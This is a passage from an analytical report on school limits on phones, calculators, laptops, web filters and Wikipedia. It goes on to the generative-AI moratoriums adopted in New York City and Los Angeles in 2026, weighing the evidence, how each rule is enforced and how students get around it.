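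Wellbeing fell by about 0.2 SD in the first year with pouches, but by the third year it was about 0.16 SD higher than it would have been without them. The Ford School of Public Policy announced the study with a headline that pouches "improve student well-being over time". Zaske, writing for Stanford, suggested there could be gains "if schools persist". The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences quoted Matthew Gentzkow, one of the researchers, as saying there was "solid evidence of real benefits" from these policies.

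For wellbeing, the evidence is much less solid than that. The headline assumes that students disliked the pouches at first and then adapted, but the study did not observe any group of schools going through both stages:

| Schools that adopted pouches in | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Little change | Some improvement | Clear improvement |
| 2023–24 | No usable data | No usable data | After the data end |
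| 2024–25 | Large fall | After the data end | After the data end |

The first-year fall in wellbeing comes mainly from the schools that started in 2024–25, and the third-year rise comes entirely from those that started in 2022–23, where wellbeing had barely fallen. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of time from differences between these groups.

The early adopters may have been better suited to pouches. A school that bought them in 2022, before the wave of state laws, probably had a principal and teachers who wanted them. Some later adopters may have been responding to a new law or copying a neighbouring district, and had less support from staff. If so, schools buying pouches now might resemble the later group and see no recovery.

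The early adopters' improvement is also uncertain because there is little earlier data to compare it with. The wellbeing data begin in 2018–19 and the researchers excluded the two main pandemic years, which leaves at most two years of surveys, 2018–19 and 2021–22, from before these schools adopted pouches. Any check for parallel trends between these schools and the comparison schools must therefore rely on a single change measured across the pandemic. Students' mood could have been recovering at a different pace in the early-adopting schools for reasons unrelated to phones.

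Averaged over all years and schools, the estimated effect on wellbeing is a fall of about 0.1 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.03. This average depends heavily on first-year results, so it is a poor guide to what happens later. But Allcott and colleagues had said in advance that they would rely mainly on such averages and treat single-year figures with more caution. The headlines instead emphasized the single-year figures.

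The wellbeing analysis uses only 3,382 yearly school averages, from fewer than 700 schools a year, compared with more than 214,000 averages in the test-score analysis. Schools choose which questions to include, and those that take part are larger, more urban and in somewhat richer areas than American schools in general. Because Panorama kept the schools anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether phone use had fallen in these schools.

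The estimated overall effect, −0.31 standard deviations of school averages, is also larger in size than the effects for high schools (−0.16) and middle schools (−0.18), although one would expect it to lie between them. This can happen when researchers adjust a small sample differently in each analysis, and it suggests that the exact numbers deserve little weight.

The sizes of the fall and the rise are uncertain because they depend on the assumption that 10% of the variance in students' answers lies between schools. Goodyear and colleagues found that the share for wellbeing was only 5% in their English schools. With that share, the first-year fall would be about 0.13 SD instead of 0.2, and the third-year gain about 0.11 instead of 0.16. The smaller figures are easier to believe, since a gain of 0.16 SD from locking up phones during school hours would be nearly twice the gain from giving up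 Facebook for a month.

All these results come from the May 2026 version of the study. Later surveys could test adaptation directly, because the 2024–25 adopters will complete their third year with pouches in spring 2027. If their students then report better wellbeing than students at similar schools, adaptation will become the most likely explanation. Until then, a school adopting pouches should take the risk of a bad first year seriously and not promise parents that the pouches will bring benefits later.

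Evidence from other countries is also inconclusive. Norwegian girls made fewer visits to specialists for psychological symptoms after schools banned phones, but those estimates have serious problems. Goodyear and colleagues found no sign that the difference in wellbeing between restrictive and permissive schools varied by sex.

### What students and teachers report

In Brazilian surveys, most students reported paying better attention after schools restricted phones. But teachers reported more anxiety among students, and students reported more boredom.

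These answers can all be true. A student may follow a maths lesson better without a phone and then be bored at lunch. Boredom isn't necessarily harmful, since it may lead a student to join a football game, but the surveys don't show whether it did. Teachers' reports of anxiety are harder to interpret, because teachers can see that students are restless but have to guess what they feel.

Surveys like these are good evidence of how people experience a ban. They can reveal problems that test scores would miss, such as a dull lunch break, and help a school decide what to offer instead of phones. They are weaker evidence of how much a ban changed, because people asked whether it improved their attention have to remember what their attention was like before. They may also repeat what they have heard adults say about phones. Many other things can affect students' anxiety, so without a comparison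 group nobody can tell how much the ban contributed.

SMART Schools and the pouch study also rely on students' own answers, but their questions about feelings didn't require students to judge a phone rule, so students' opinions of the rule were less likely to affect their answers.

The share of American teenagers who told Silver and colleagues that phone rules made them less happy fell sharply between October 2025 and May 2026. This supports the idea that students adapt to the rules, and that they do so within months instead of years. However, it doesn't show that students are happier than they were before the rules.

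### The case for social life at school

Some people would support a phone ban even if it had no measurable effect on mental health. They see school as one of the few places where young people spend hours together every day, and they think a lunch hour spent talking is better than one spent scrolling. Similarly, head teachers don't usually wait for proof of a mental health benefit before starting a choir or requiring pupils to eat together.

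This view also explains why a rule might achieve what individual students can't. A girl who puts her phone away at lunch gains little if everyone else at the table is looking at theirs, but she has people to talk to if all the phones are gone. Some students might therefore prefer a phone-free lunch but keep using their phones as long as their friends do.

The argument still depends on the claim that students without phones spend more time with each other and are glad of it. Allcott and colleagues consider this plausible, but their sources are a New York Magazine article by Anya Kamenetz, *How the Phone Ban Saved High School*, and a report by the pouch supplier Yondr. Goodyear and colleagues list face-to-face interaction as a subject for future research. The wellbeing index in the pouch study includes how often students felt lonely and how often they felt loved, so if pouches had quickly improved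 friendships, some of that should have appeared in the index in the first year.

Researchers could test the claim more directly by counting how many students talk at lunch before and after a ban, or by asking students each term whom they ate with and whether they have a close friend at school. They should look separately at students with few friends at school, because a phone may be their only way to reach someone they like during the day. A ban could make lunch worse for these students even if it improves lunch on average.

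Phone bans also raise a disagreement about values that no study can resolve. In the Gallup survey, parents rated how much pouches would help students get along at 0.46, while students rated it at 0.14. A student who would rather message a cousin than talk to classmates may reasonably ask why the school's idea of a good lunch should override their own. Schools restrict children's choices for their benefit, but this is easier to justify when the benefit is clear or the restriction is minor.

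A school that accepts the social argument has a reason to ban phones at lunch and between lessons, when bell-to-bell bans seem to reduce phone use most. It doesn't need pouches if a cheaper rule keeps phones away at those times. It should tell parents that the ban is meant to make the school day more sociable, because the evidence doesn't justify presenting the ban as a treatment for anxiety or depression.

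## What did limits on calculators, laptops and websites show?

The argument over calculators in maths lessons is a closer precedent than phone bans for any tool that can complete a practice exercise, because calculators do part of students' work, while phones mainly distract them from it. Limits on laptops, websites and Wikipedia help to show what kinds of rule schools can keep up for years.

### The argument over calculators

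Calculators quickly became cheap. By the mid-1970s simple ones cost less than $20, and shops had sold about 12 million in 1974 alone, TIME magazine reported. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, a US association, encouraged their use in lessons in *A Position Statement on Calculators in the Classroom* (1979). Around the same time, a national assessment found that 75% of American 9-year-olds and 85% of 17-year-olds owned a calculator or had one available, according to *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (1981). Schools could still ban calculators in lessons, but they could not stop students from using them for homework.

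Classrooms changed much more slowly. More than a decade after prices fell, schools still had few calculators because parents and teachers resisted them, the researcher Marilyn Suydam said in the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*. She said parents who insisted that schools buy computers often opposed calculators. In 1986 the NCTM called for all students to be able to use calculators in lessons and related exams. Mathis (1988) reported in *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* that several heads of state education departments had deep reservations when the NCTM asked them to endorse this. By 2005, after years of criticism, the NCTM was emphasising a "balance" between calculators and pencil-and-paper work, according to Cavanagh's *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms* (2005).

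English exam boards compromised earlier. By 1978 most of them allowed calculators in at least some maths papers at age 16, according to Foxman and Duffin's *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?* (1997). In 1982 the Cockcroft Committee, which reported on maths teaching, asked the boards to let all pupils use calculators in their exams by 1985. Primary schools still made little use of them. Foxman and Duffin cite surveys in which many primary teachers said they supported calculators but were reluctant to use them in class, and significant numbers of teachers and students thought using one was cheating.

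England's national tests for 11-year-olds used the same compromise. Until 2014 pupils took a mental arithmetic paper, a maths paper with calculators and one without, according to a BBC article archived by News Sniffer. In one question from the calculator paper, printed in Headteacher Update's *Calculators banned from key stage 2 maths tests*, pupils had to work out the money collected from selling 23 tickets at £2.75 each. A calculator lets the question test whether pupils know to multiply, separately from whether they can do the multiplication. Without one, a wrong answer doesn't show which of the two went wrong.

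In November 2012 the education minister Elizabeth Truss announced that the tests would exclude calculators from 2014. BBC News' *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests* reported that Truss wanted pupils to be confident in basic arithmetic first, and that the leader of a teachers' union called the ban "a retrograde step". In its announcement, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Government bans calculators in tests for 11-year-olds* (2012), the government said that 98% of ten-year-olds in England were allowed calculators in maths lessons. That figure measures how many pupils were allowed calculators, not how often they used them, and the earlier surveys suggest that permission and use can differ a great deal.

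Truss expected the test change to affect lessons too, by reducing pupils' dependence on calculators for simple sums. *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn't add up* (Stacey, 2014) found little sign of dependence. Stacey's organisation, the National Foundation for Educational Research, had stopped allowing calculators in one of its tests for nine- and ten-year-olds. Pupils who took it without calculators scored slightly higher on average than pupils of similar ability who had taken it with calculators two years earlier. They did significantly worse on only two of the 30 questions.

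This is good evidence that most pupils could manage that test without a calculator, but weaker evidence that the ban was unnecessary, because one group sat the test before Truss's announcement and the other after it. Teachers of the later group may already have been spending more time on written methods because they knew the national tests were about to change. Later national results can't show the ban's effect on arithmetic either, because the ban applied across England at once and changed the test used to measure it.

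### What could students do without the calculator?

Researchers have much better evidence on calculators in lessons. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) and Aimee Ellington (2003) each published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many separate studies. They covered 79 and 54 studies, most of them American, that compared students taught with and without calculators. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) summarise both in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, a review for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds education research. The effects of being taught with calculators, in SD, were:

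| What the test measured | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, without calculators in the test | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, with calculators in the test | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The first row is the most relevant to the fear that a tool will stop students from learning. On average, students who had used calculators in lessons could calculate without them about as well as other students, or slightly better. So keeping calculators out of lessons probably would not have improved the average student's arithmetic.

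The second row shows that a test can mislead when students still have the tool. An effect of 0.41 SD would be very large for a change in teaching, but some of it comes from the calculator itself, or from practice in using it, rather than from better arithmetic. The gap between the rows depends on the skills included. For a broader group of skills that Ellington called operational, the effect was 0.17 SD when the test excluded calculators and 0.32 SD when it allowed them. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an older review of 34 studies, also found benefits for computation, especially when the tests allowed calculators.

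Younger pupils may be an exception. Hembree and Dessart found that grade 4 students (ages nine and ten) taught with calculators scored 0.15 SD worse on tests taken without them. That figure comes from only seven studies, but Suydam had also concluded in 1979 that calculators did no harm provided students had learned the basics first. International test results from 2007 fit this pattern. Countries that let pupils use calculators freely scored lower than others in Year 5 (ages nine and ten) and higher in Year 9 (ages 13 and 14). This is weak evidence because countries differ in many other ways. Foxman and Duffin note that high scorers in 1991 included Korea and Switzerland, where calculators were introduced late in secondary school, but also France, which did not ban them.

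How teachers used calculators seems to matter more than whether they allowed them. In the Calculator-Aware Number curriculum, an English project that began in 1986, children could explore calculators from the age of six. Instead of the standard written methods, teachers taught them to break numbers apart, calculate in their heads, and decide for themselves when a calculator was worth using. A follow-up study by Kenneth Ruthven found that these children were more fluent in arithmetic than a comparison group and used calculators less often.

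Handing out calculators alone would not produce that result. The project's schools had agreed to take part and received a lot of support, and their teachers had changed the whole maths course. Foxman and Duffin doubted that other schools could reproduce the results using only a research summary. Most of the studies in Ellington's meta-analysis tested students immediately after the teaching ended, so they can't show whether the skills lasted. The meta-analyses also measured the effect of calculators that teachers had planned for, which may differ from the effect of a calculator that a student uses secretly to finish homework.

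Hodgen and colleagues conclude that primary pupils should not use calculators every day but that secondary students should have freer access. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* takes a more cautious position on England's test ban. It compares calculators to dictionaries, which pupils don't take into spelling tests but should know how to use. This is a reasonable defence of having one paper without calculators, but it doesn't explain why no test should allow them.

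### Laptops at West Point

Laptops are closer to phones, because the worry is mainly that students will use them for something other than classwork. The strongest single piece of US evidence on any classroom device is a randomised trial of laptop use at the US Military Academy at West Point, reported in *The impact of computer usage on academic performance* (Carter, Greenberg and Walker, 2017).

The trial covered 50 classes of an introductory economics course in 2015, with 726 second-year students. The academy assigned students to classes at random within each time slot, and the researchers assigned each class one of three rules. Some classes banned laptops and tablets. Others let students use them freely, although the professor could stop someone who was obviously distracted. In the remaining classes, students could use only a tablet, which had to lie flat on the desk where the professor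 could see the screen. Every professor taught at least one class with the ban and one without it, so any apparent benefit of the ban couldn't be due merely to better teachers choosing it.

All the students took the same final exam. The researchers used only the questions that a computer had marked, because some professors seemed to mark essays generously to help borderline students pass. The results appear in Education Next's *Should Professors Ban Laptops?*, the researchers' own account for general readers:

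| Rule | Students using a device | Average exam score | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laptops or tablets | None allowed | 72.9% | Comparison group |
| Tablets flat on the desk | About 40% | 71.4% | −0.17 SD |
| Laptops and tablets allowed | About 80% | 70.5% | −0.18 SD |

Allowing laptops lowered students' scores by 0.18 SD, or about seven percentile points in the middle of the class. Requiring tablets to lie flat did no better. If devices harmed only the students who used them, a flat tablet would have to do nearly twice as much damage to each user as an unrestricted laptop, which is hard to believe. The similar result may be due to chance, since the trial was too small to tell the two effects apart. Devices may also distract students sitting nearby, as Faria Sana and colleagues found in a 2013 laboratory experiment, or change how professors teach.

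The West Point effect of 0.18 SD is much larger than any average effect of lockable phone pouches, partly because the West Point rule took devices from about 80% of students, while teachers' estimates suggest that pouches stop about 23% from using phones in class. Scaling the effect down in proportion gives about 0.05 SD, which is still about six times the gain in growth that the Harvard-led pouch study found. Some of the remaining difference is probably due to the exam, which covered exactly what the professors had taught in those lessons, whereas a national reading test reflects many years of learning in and out of school.

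West Point's students were adults in classes of about 15, with strict discipline and a strong career incentive to do well, so distraction might be worse in an ordinary school. But they used laptops mainly for taking notes, an optional use, whereas in many schools the lesson itself is on the laptop. Carter and colleagues did not test exercises designed for computers, and they warn against concluding that all computer use is harmful. They also couldn't tell whether students lost marks because of distraction, poorer notes or different teaching. Their trial supports a rule that laptops stay closed unless the teacher has a use for them.

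### School web filters

Schools that want students to use laptops usually restrict what the laptops can open. In the United States, the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 gives them a financial reason to do so. Schools that receive discounts on internet access through a federal programme called E-rate must block pictures that are obscene, show child sexual abuse or are harmful to minors, according to the Federal Communications Commission's guide to the act, but the requirement does not cover text.

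Most schools block far more than that. Filter companies sort websites into categories, and each district chooses which to block. The companies treat the lists of sites as trade secrets, so a district doesn't know exactly what it has blocked. For *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), The Markup, a technology news site, obtained records from 16 districts in 11 states. Their filters logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month, though many of these were advertisements and other parts of pages that a student wouldn't miss. Schools install filters to protect children from harm, but in practice the filters work mostly to limit distraction. Games and social media were the most frequently blocked categories, while pornography and nudity did not reach the top ten in any of the 13 districts that shared their categories.

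School web filters can block legitimate schoolwork by mistake. A Georgia district's filter blocked videos about Picasso and a physics lesson, and a high school student in Missouri couldn't read analyses of the *Odyssey*. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) describes a Spanish teacher in California who planned a 90-minute lesson around links to the broadcaster Telemundo, only for students to find them all blocked. Other blocks are deliberate. The Missouri student's district blocked middle school students from the website of the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among young LGBTQ people, but allowed sites that oppose gay rights.

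Districts have little reason to correct such errors. A district that fails to filter pornography can lose its E-rate discount, but the law sets no penalty for blocking too much. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the law in a case about public libraries, partly because people aged 17 and over could ask staff to unblock a site. Only three of the 16 districts in The Markup's records let students make such requests directly.

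*Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports on a Center for Democracy & Technology survey of teachers and high school students. Among those whose schools used filters, 71% of students and 68% of teachers said a filter had blocked something a student needed for an assignment. The center, a digital rights group, is critical of filters, but the close agreement between students and teachers makes the figures more believable. The survey also found that 62% of students said they had got around the filter, but it doesn't show how many did so to play games rather than to finish homework.

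Students can often get around a filter easily because it covers only school devices, school accounts and the school's network. Brooke O'Dell, a student in Missouri, told The Markup that when her school laptop blocked a document, she opened it on her phone using mobile data and emailed it to herself. A bell-to-bell phone ban would prevent this during the school day, for research as well as for games. Some filters keep working after school. WIRED's *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* describes a student in Albuquerque who searched for the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage around dinner time and got the district's block page. A student with a personal laptop at home can switch devices, so filters are most restrictive for students whose only computer belongs to the school.

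### Middlebury's rule on Wikipedia

In January 2007 the history department at Middlebury College in Vermont adopted a rule that many people still remember as a ban on Wikipedia. Neil Waters, who taught Japanese history there, had found the same error in six final papers and traced it to Wikipedia. He proposed a two-part rule, which he set out in an essay for the student newspaper (Waters, 2007). Students were responsible for the accuracy of what they wrote and could not blame Wikipedia for mistakes. They also could not cite it, "even though it may lead one to a citable source".

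Students could therefore still read Wikipedia. The department had considered and rejected a ban on using it, partly because students would ignore one. "I'm not in the business of promulgating unenforceable edicts", its chair, Don Wyatt, said in Jaschik's *A Stand Against Wikipedia* (2007). Wyatt doubted that anyone would reject a paper over a single Wikipedia footnote, but said repeated violations would lower the grade. A spokeswoman for Wikipedia called the policy sensible because university students shouldn't normally cite an encyclopedia. Newspapers still misreported the policy as a ban on using the site, as in The New York Sun's headline *Middlebury College Bans Use of Wikipedia*.

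Wyatt was probably right about enforcement, because professors can check what students cite but not what they read. In a 2009 survey of 2,300 students at six other US colleges, 52% said they frequently used Wikipedia for background information even if an instructor had advised against it, according to the University of Washington's *UW study finds Wikipedia first stop for many student researchers* (2010).

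Students could get around the citation rule by copying a claim from Wikipedia and leaving out the footnote. The first part of the rule partly closed this gap by making students responsible for any error, but it didn't address copied claims that were true. Some librarians also thought teaching students to check Wikipedia against other sources would be more useful than telling them not to cite it.

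Four years later, a history student told The Middlebury Campus (*Academic jury still out on Wikipedia*, 2011) that he had never seen the rule on a syllabus and that professors seemed to assume students knew it. The rule may have lasted as a habit partly because it matched what historians already expected of footnotes. Nobody measured whether students' papers became more accurate.

### Which limits lasted?

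These rules limit a tool by age or stage, by task, or by network, and each depends on different people to enforce it:

| Limit | Example | Who enforces it | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| By age or stage | Calculators only from late primary school | Teachers, in every lesson | Students have the tool at home |
| By task or exam | A paper without calculators; no citing Wikipedia | Exam supervisors, or whoever marks the paper | Work that nobody sees |
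| By network | Web filters | Software | Other devices and mobile data |

Limits on calculators in exams have lasted longest with the least trouble. English exam boards had such limits by 1978, and in 2012 people were still arguing about which papers should allow calculators, not whether supervisors could keep them out. An exam lasts an hour or two, everyone is in one room, and a calculator on a desk is easy to see. Allowing calculators in only some papers also gave parents who worried about arithmetic a paper that tested it, while teachers who wanted harder problems could still set them.

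Limits by school stage have lasted too, though the starting age keeps changing. In 2012 England's curriculum suggested introducing calculators at seven, and the draft of its replacement delayed this until late primary school. Japan and Korea waited until well into secondary school. There is some evidence for starting later, but not enough to determine the right age. Limits by stage also require more judgement from teachers than exam rules do. According to the National Education Policy Center, American maths teachers have consistently asked for training in when to use calculators and when not to.

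Web filters have lasted for more than 20 years for a different reason. *CIPA*, a page from USAC, which runs the E-rate programme, explains that schools must still certify that they use filters to get discounts on internet access. Teachers' complaints about blocked lessons don't affect that funding. The survival of filters is therefore poor evidence that they work. New Jersey's pager law similarly remained law long after people stopped worrying about pagers. Filters can block a website on a school laptop during a lesson, but they can't control how a student writes an essay at home. The same is true of the blocks that some schools later placed on chatbots.

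## What AI restrictions have schools adopted?

American school districts have restricted generative AI in two waves. Starting in December 2022, several districts blocked ChatGPT, and the largest lifted its block within months. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles barred generative AI tools in general, New York in its lower grades and Los Angeles in every grade.

### The ChatGPT blocks of 2022–23

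OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and students soon found that it could do many of their assignments. Los Angeles blocked it in December. New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

Los Angeles said it wanted to protect academic honesty while it weighed the tool's risks and benefits. New York's education department cited harm to students' learning and doubts about whether the chatbot's answers were safe and accurate. Neither cited distraction, the main complaint about phones.

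New York changed course in May 2023, when its schools chancellor, David Banks, wanted to embrace ChatGPT's potential. He called the first reaction knee-jerk and argued that it had overlooked how the tool could help students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. In August, the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said the district was considering a more permissive policy. The rule it eventually adopted let students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools once they had completed digital citizenship lessons and reviewed its responsible-use policy, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive.

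Banks based his argument on students' future rather than on the block's effects. Nobody seems to have measured whether students used ChatGPT less or wrote more of their own essays while the block was in force. Like other school web filters, the blocks didn't cover students' own phones and computers. Officials quickly changed their minds about the blocks, but that is poor evidence on whether a better-enforced rule would work.

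### New York City's moratorium

New York's next policy, a draft from March 2026, sorted uses of AI by traffic-light colours. Mills Rodrigo reports that almost all student use fell under yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents objected strongly, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

The replacement is much stricter. On September 2, 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI tools that students use themselves. It applies from 2-K (the city's classes for two-year-olds) through eighth grade and covers nearly 600,000 students, about two thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade.

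Mamdani argued that young children should "wrestle with tough problems on their own" and learn alongside teachers and classmates. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), he said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. He also thanked Governor Kathy Hochul for "helping pave the way" by working to ban phones in schools. State senator Jabari Brisport made the comparison with phones more directly, saying that officials had taken too long to respond to smartphones and social media.

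High school students may use generative AI in career courses that require it, under a teacher's supervision, and in five pilot programmes. All of them must also complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its proper uses. The pilots can take up to 50,000 students, in at most five classes per school, and each student may join only one. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* lists the expected weekly use of each tool:

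| Approved tool | What students do with it | Expected use per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and using evidence in English classes | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Step-by-step maths practice, in class only | 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Guided practice on texts or videos the teacher picks | 20–40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Assignment-specific apps; checking AI output for bias | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
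| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects on community problems | One period a week |

The figures for Brisk Teaching are slightly inconsistent, since the district also describes sessions of 10 to 15 minutes once or twice a week, which total 30 minutes at most. By either figure, the pilots involve little AI use. A student who uses ChatGPT for homework could spend more time with it in one evening than a student using Quill spends on it in a week.

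The moratorium exempts assistive technology included in students' special-education or disability plans, as well as other tools needed by students who have disabilities or are still learning English. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) gives the example of eye-tracking technology for students with cerebral palsy, and reports that required computer-based reading and maths assessments may also continue.

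Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons and handle routine work, but not to grade, monitor behaviour, or decide whether a student moves up a grade or graduates. The same policy also limits screen time. Students through second grade should have no individual screen time in class, and the recommended daily limit is 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8.

### Los Angeles's block

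The Los Angeles moratorium, which became public the same day, covers all grades but only the district's own devices and accounts. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that it keeps an estimated 378,000 students from using generative AI on school laptops and tablets. K-12 Dive reports that it applies for the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews how students might use AI in lessons and what safeguards they would need. Teachers may still use AI on district devices.

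Senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority, citing the spirit of a June school board vote to limit screen time. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reported that board members learned about it at the first meeting of their new AI committee. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches at the podium. Board member Kelly Gonez had thought the previous year's policy for older students still applied. Her colleague Nick Melvoin didn't object to the moratorium, but he was uncomfortable that the board had not authorised it and wanted the district to publicise it.

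The secrecy was probably accidental, but it makes the rule less effective. If board members did not know the rule, many teachers and students probably didn't either. Filtering software blocks a website whether or not anyone has heard of the policy, but a student using a laptop at home needs to know the rule to follow it.

### Other districts and countries

Most American districts have avoided banning AI, Mills Rodrigo writes. Tech Policy Press' *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K12 School Year* describes how Chicago and Houston instead wrote guidebooks with help from AI for Education, a company that has advised more than 40 districts. But some smaller districts have blocked ChatGPT and similar tools or restricted their use, according to Stateline reporter Robbie Sequeira, who lists examples in five states, including Kansas and Texas. In Chicago, about half the candidates in November's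 school board election signed a pledge calling for a three-year moratorium.

The federal government has left the choice of AI restrictions to districts. In an August 2026 letter, the US Department of Education said schools should not confuse concerns about educational technology with concerns about consumer technology, K-12 Dive reports. The distinction is fair for a maths program that a teacher has chosen, but harder to apply to a general chatbot that comes with a student's school account.

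Norway banned generative AI in its primary schools nationwide in June 2026, three months before New York acted, according to Stan (2026, *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*). Stan counts two such bans in Europe. If the second is meant to be Italy's Law 132/2025, the count is misleading, because that law does not ban AI in schools. It requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI, and allows those aged 14 to 17 to consent for themselves if they get a clear explanation of how the system will use their data. Schools can still set stricter rules.

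Stan points out that the European Union's AI Act regulates AI that schools use on pupils, such as grading software, but not chatbots that do pupils' homework. A school can therefore face strict requirements for an automated marking system, while the Act leaves it to decide whether pupils may write their essays with AI.

### Blocking AI on school devices

Los Angeles enforces its moratorium mainly through Lightspeed, a web filter. On school Chromebooks, Lightspeed blocks every site or app it categorises as an AI tool, and the district has similar software for tablets. Dale reports that the block also applies when a student signs in to a district account on a personal computer. But the district cannot stop a student from signing out and opening a chatbot on the same computer, and as of September it had no policy on what students may do on personal computers when signed out.

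Students can also get around the filter with their phones. In Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026), one educator says nearly all of his students can already reach Google's chatbot, Gemini, on their smartphones. Both cities restrict phones during the school day, which may help enforce their AI rules during those hours.

Filters also work less well when AI is part of a program that students need for something else. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, gives examples such as the design tool Canva, PowerPoint, translation apps and software that reads text aloud. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford University, told Klein that turning off generative AI across a whole school system may be impossible. He thinks districts that announce a ban mostly mean to block chatbots and tools that write essays or solve maths problems, and he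 expects odd borderline cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.

Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group that favours caution with AI, calls the claim that schools shouldn't try to restrict AI because it is everywhere "a lazy argument". Clancy has a point, because a filter that stops students from getting AI to write a whole essay does much of what the rule is meant to do, even if Canva still suggests a layout. Unavoidable AI features are a bigger problem when they also answer questions, as Google Search now does.

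Google Search shows an AI-written summary above its results. The Los Angeles school district first told students not to interact with these summaries, but students could hardly avoid reading them. The district has since reportedly used a third-party app to block them (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). It made no formal announcement, and the change surprised parents and students, according to a November 27 PBS News report, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026).

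By then Google had made it harder for schools to refuse AI. In early November it announced that it would turn off the AI tools in school accounts by default, as many critics of AI in schools wanted. But if administrators don't turn the tools on, their schools will also lose Google Search, and students will see a message that it is unavailable, according to McNeal's (2026) *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*. LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* says the change will begin in January.

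*Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Google says it is trying to give schools more control over its tools. Gonez, the Los Angeles board member, called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". An on/off switch gives schools more control over the chatbot but less over search, because they can no longer officially have the search engine without the AI summaries. It is unclear whether a district could turn on Google's AI to keep Search while continuing to block the summaries with other software.

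Keeping Search with AI is a significant concession for a district that wants students to do their own work. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children, gives the AI features in Google Search its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", in *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools*. The group also found that students could easily leave Gemini's tutoring mode and then get the chatbot to write a full essay.

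### Purchasing rules and teachers

New York relies more on its power as a buyer. Officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 citywide software contracts, and that schools would stop using any product whose AI the company could not turn off. Chalkbeat reports that they did not publish a list of the 38. The contracts include Amira, a digital reading tutor used by 222 of the city's roughly 1,600 schools, and the digital version of a widely used reading curriculum from Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, though the company says its elementary reading programme contains no student-facing AI. Principals will struggle to decide whether a product contains AI if the city and the supplier can't agree.

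New York City principals can also buy software directly. After freezing new purchases for nearly two months, the city let them resume but added a review by its technology, legal and contracts teams for requests under $25,000. An official warned principals that the added review would take time. The city's standard software review checks privacy and security but not effectiveness, so a tool can pass without evidence that it helps students. The school system says it is working to extend its evaluations to bias and effectiveness.

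Contract rules apply before a product reaches a classroom, so teachers do not have to catch anyone using it. The rules do not cover free websites or software a school already has, so the city depends on its staff for those. Officials did not describe a clear way to check that schools follow the policy, and Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to carry it out. Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, worried that schools and individual teachers would have to work out "after the fact" whether their software was allowed. Teachers made a similar complaint about phone rules, although phones are easier to identify than prohibited software.

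### Homework, supervised writing and detection software

New York's new rules don't tell teachers what to do about a student who uses a chatbot at home to write an essay. Critics had complained about the same omission in the March draft. Chalkbeat reports that Samuels replied that teachers had dealt with AI cheating for years and that schools would need parents' help. Teachers may find that reply unsatisfying. In the NPR/Ipsos poll that Walker cites, 57% of teachers said AI makes it harder to judge what students know, and more than half said their school had given them no guidance on handling it.

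A teacher can avoid much of the problem by having students write in class, by hand or on a locked-down laptop. This works for the same reason as a maths exam without calculators. But it takes lesson time from other work, and it doesn't suit a research paper that students need weeks to write. Neither city required in-class writing in its announcement.

Some teachers instead use detection software, which estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. Early detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it that July. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers and found that they wrongly flagged 61% of the essays on average.

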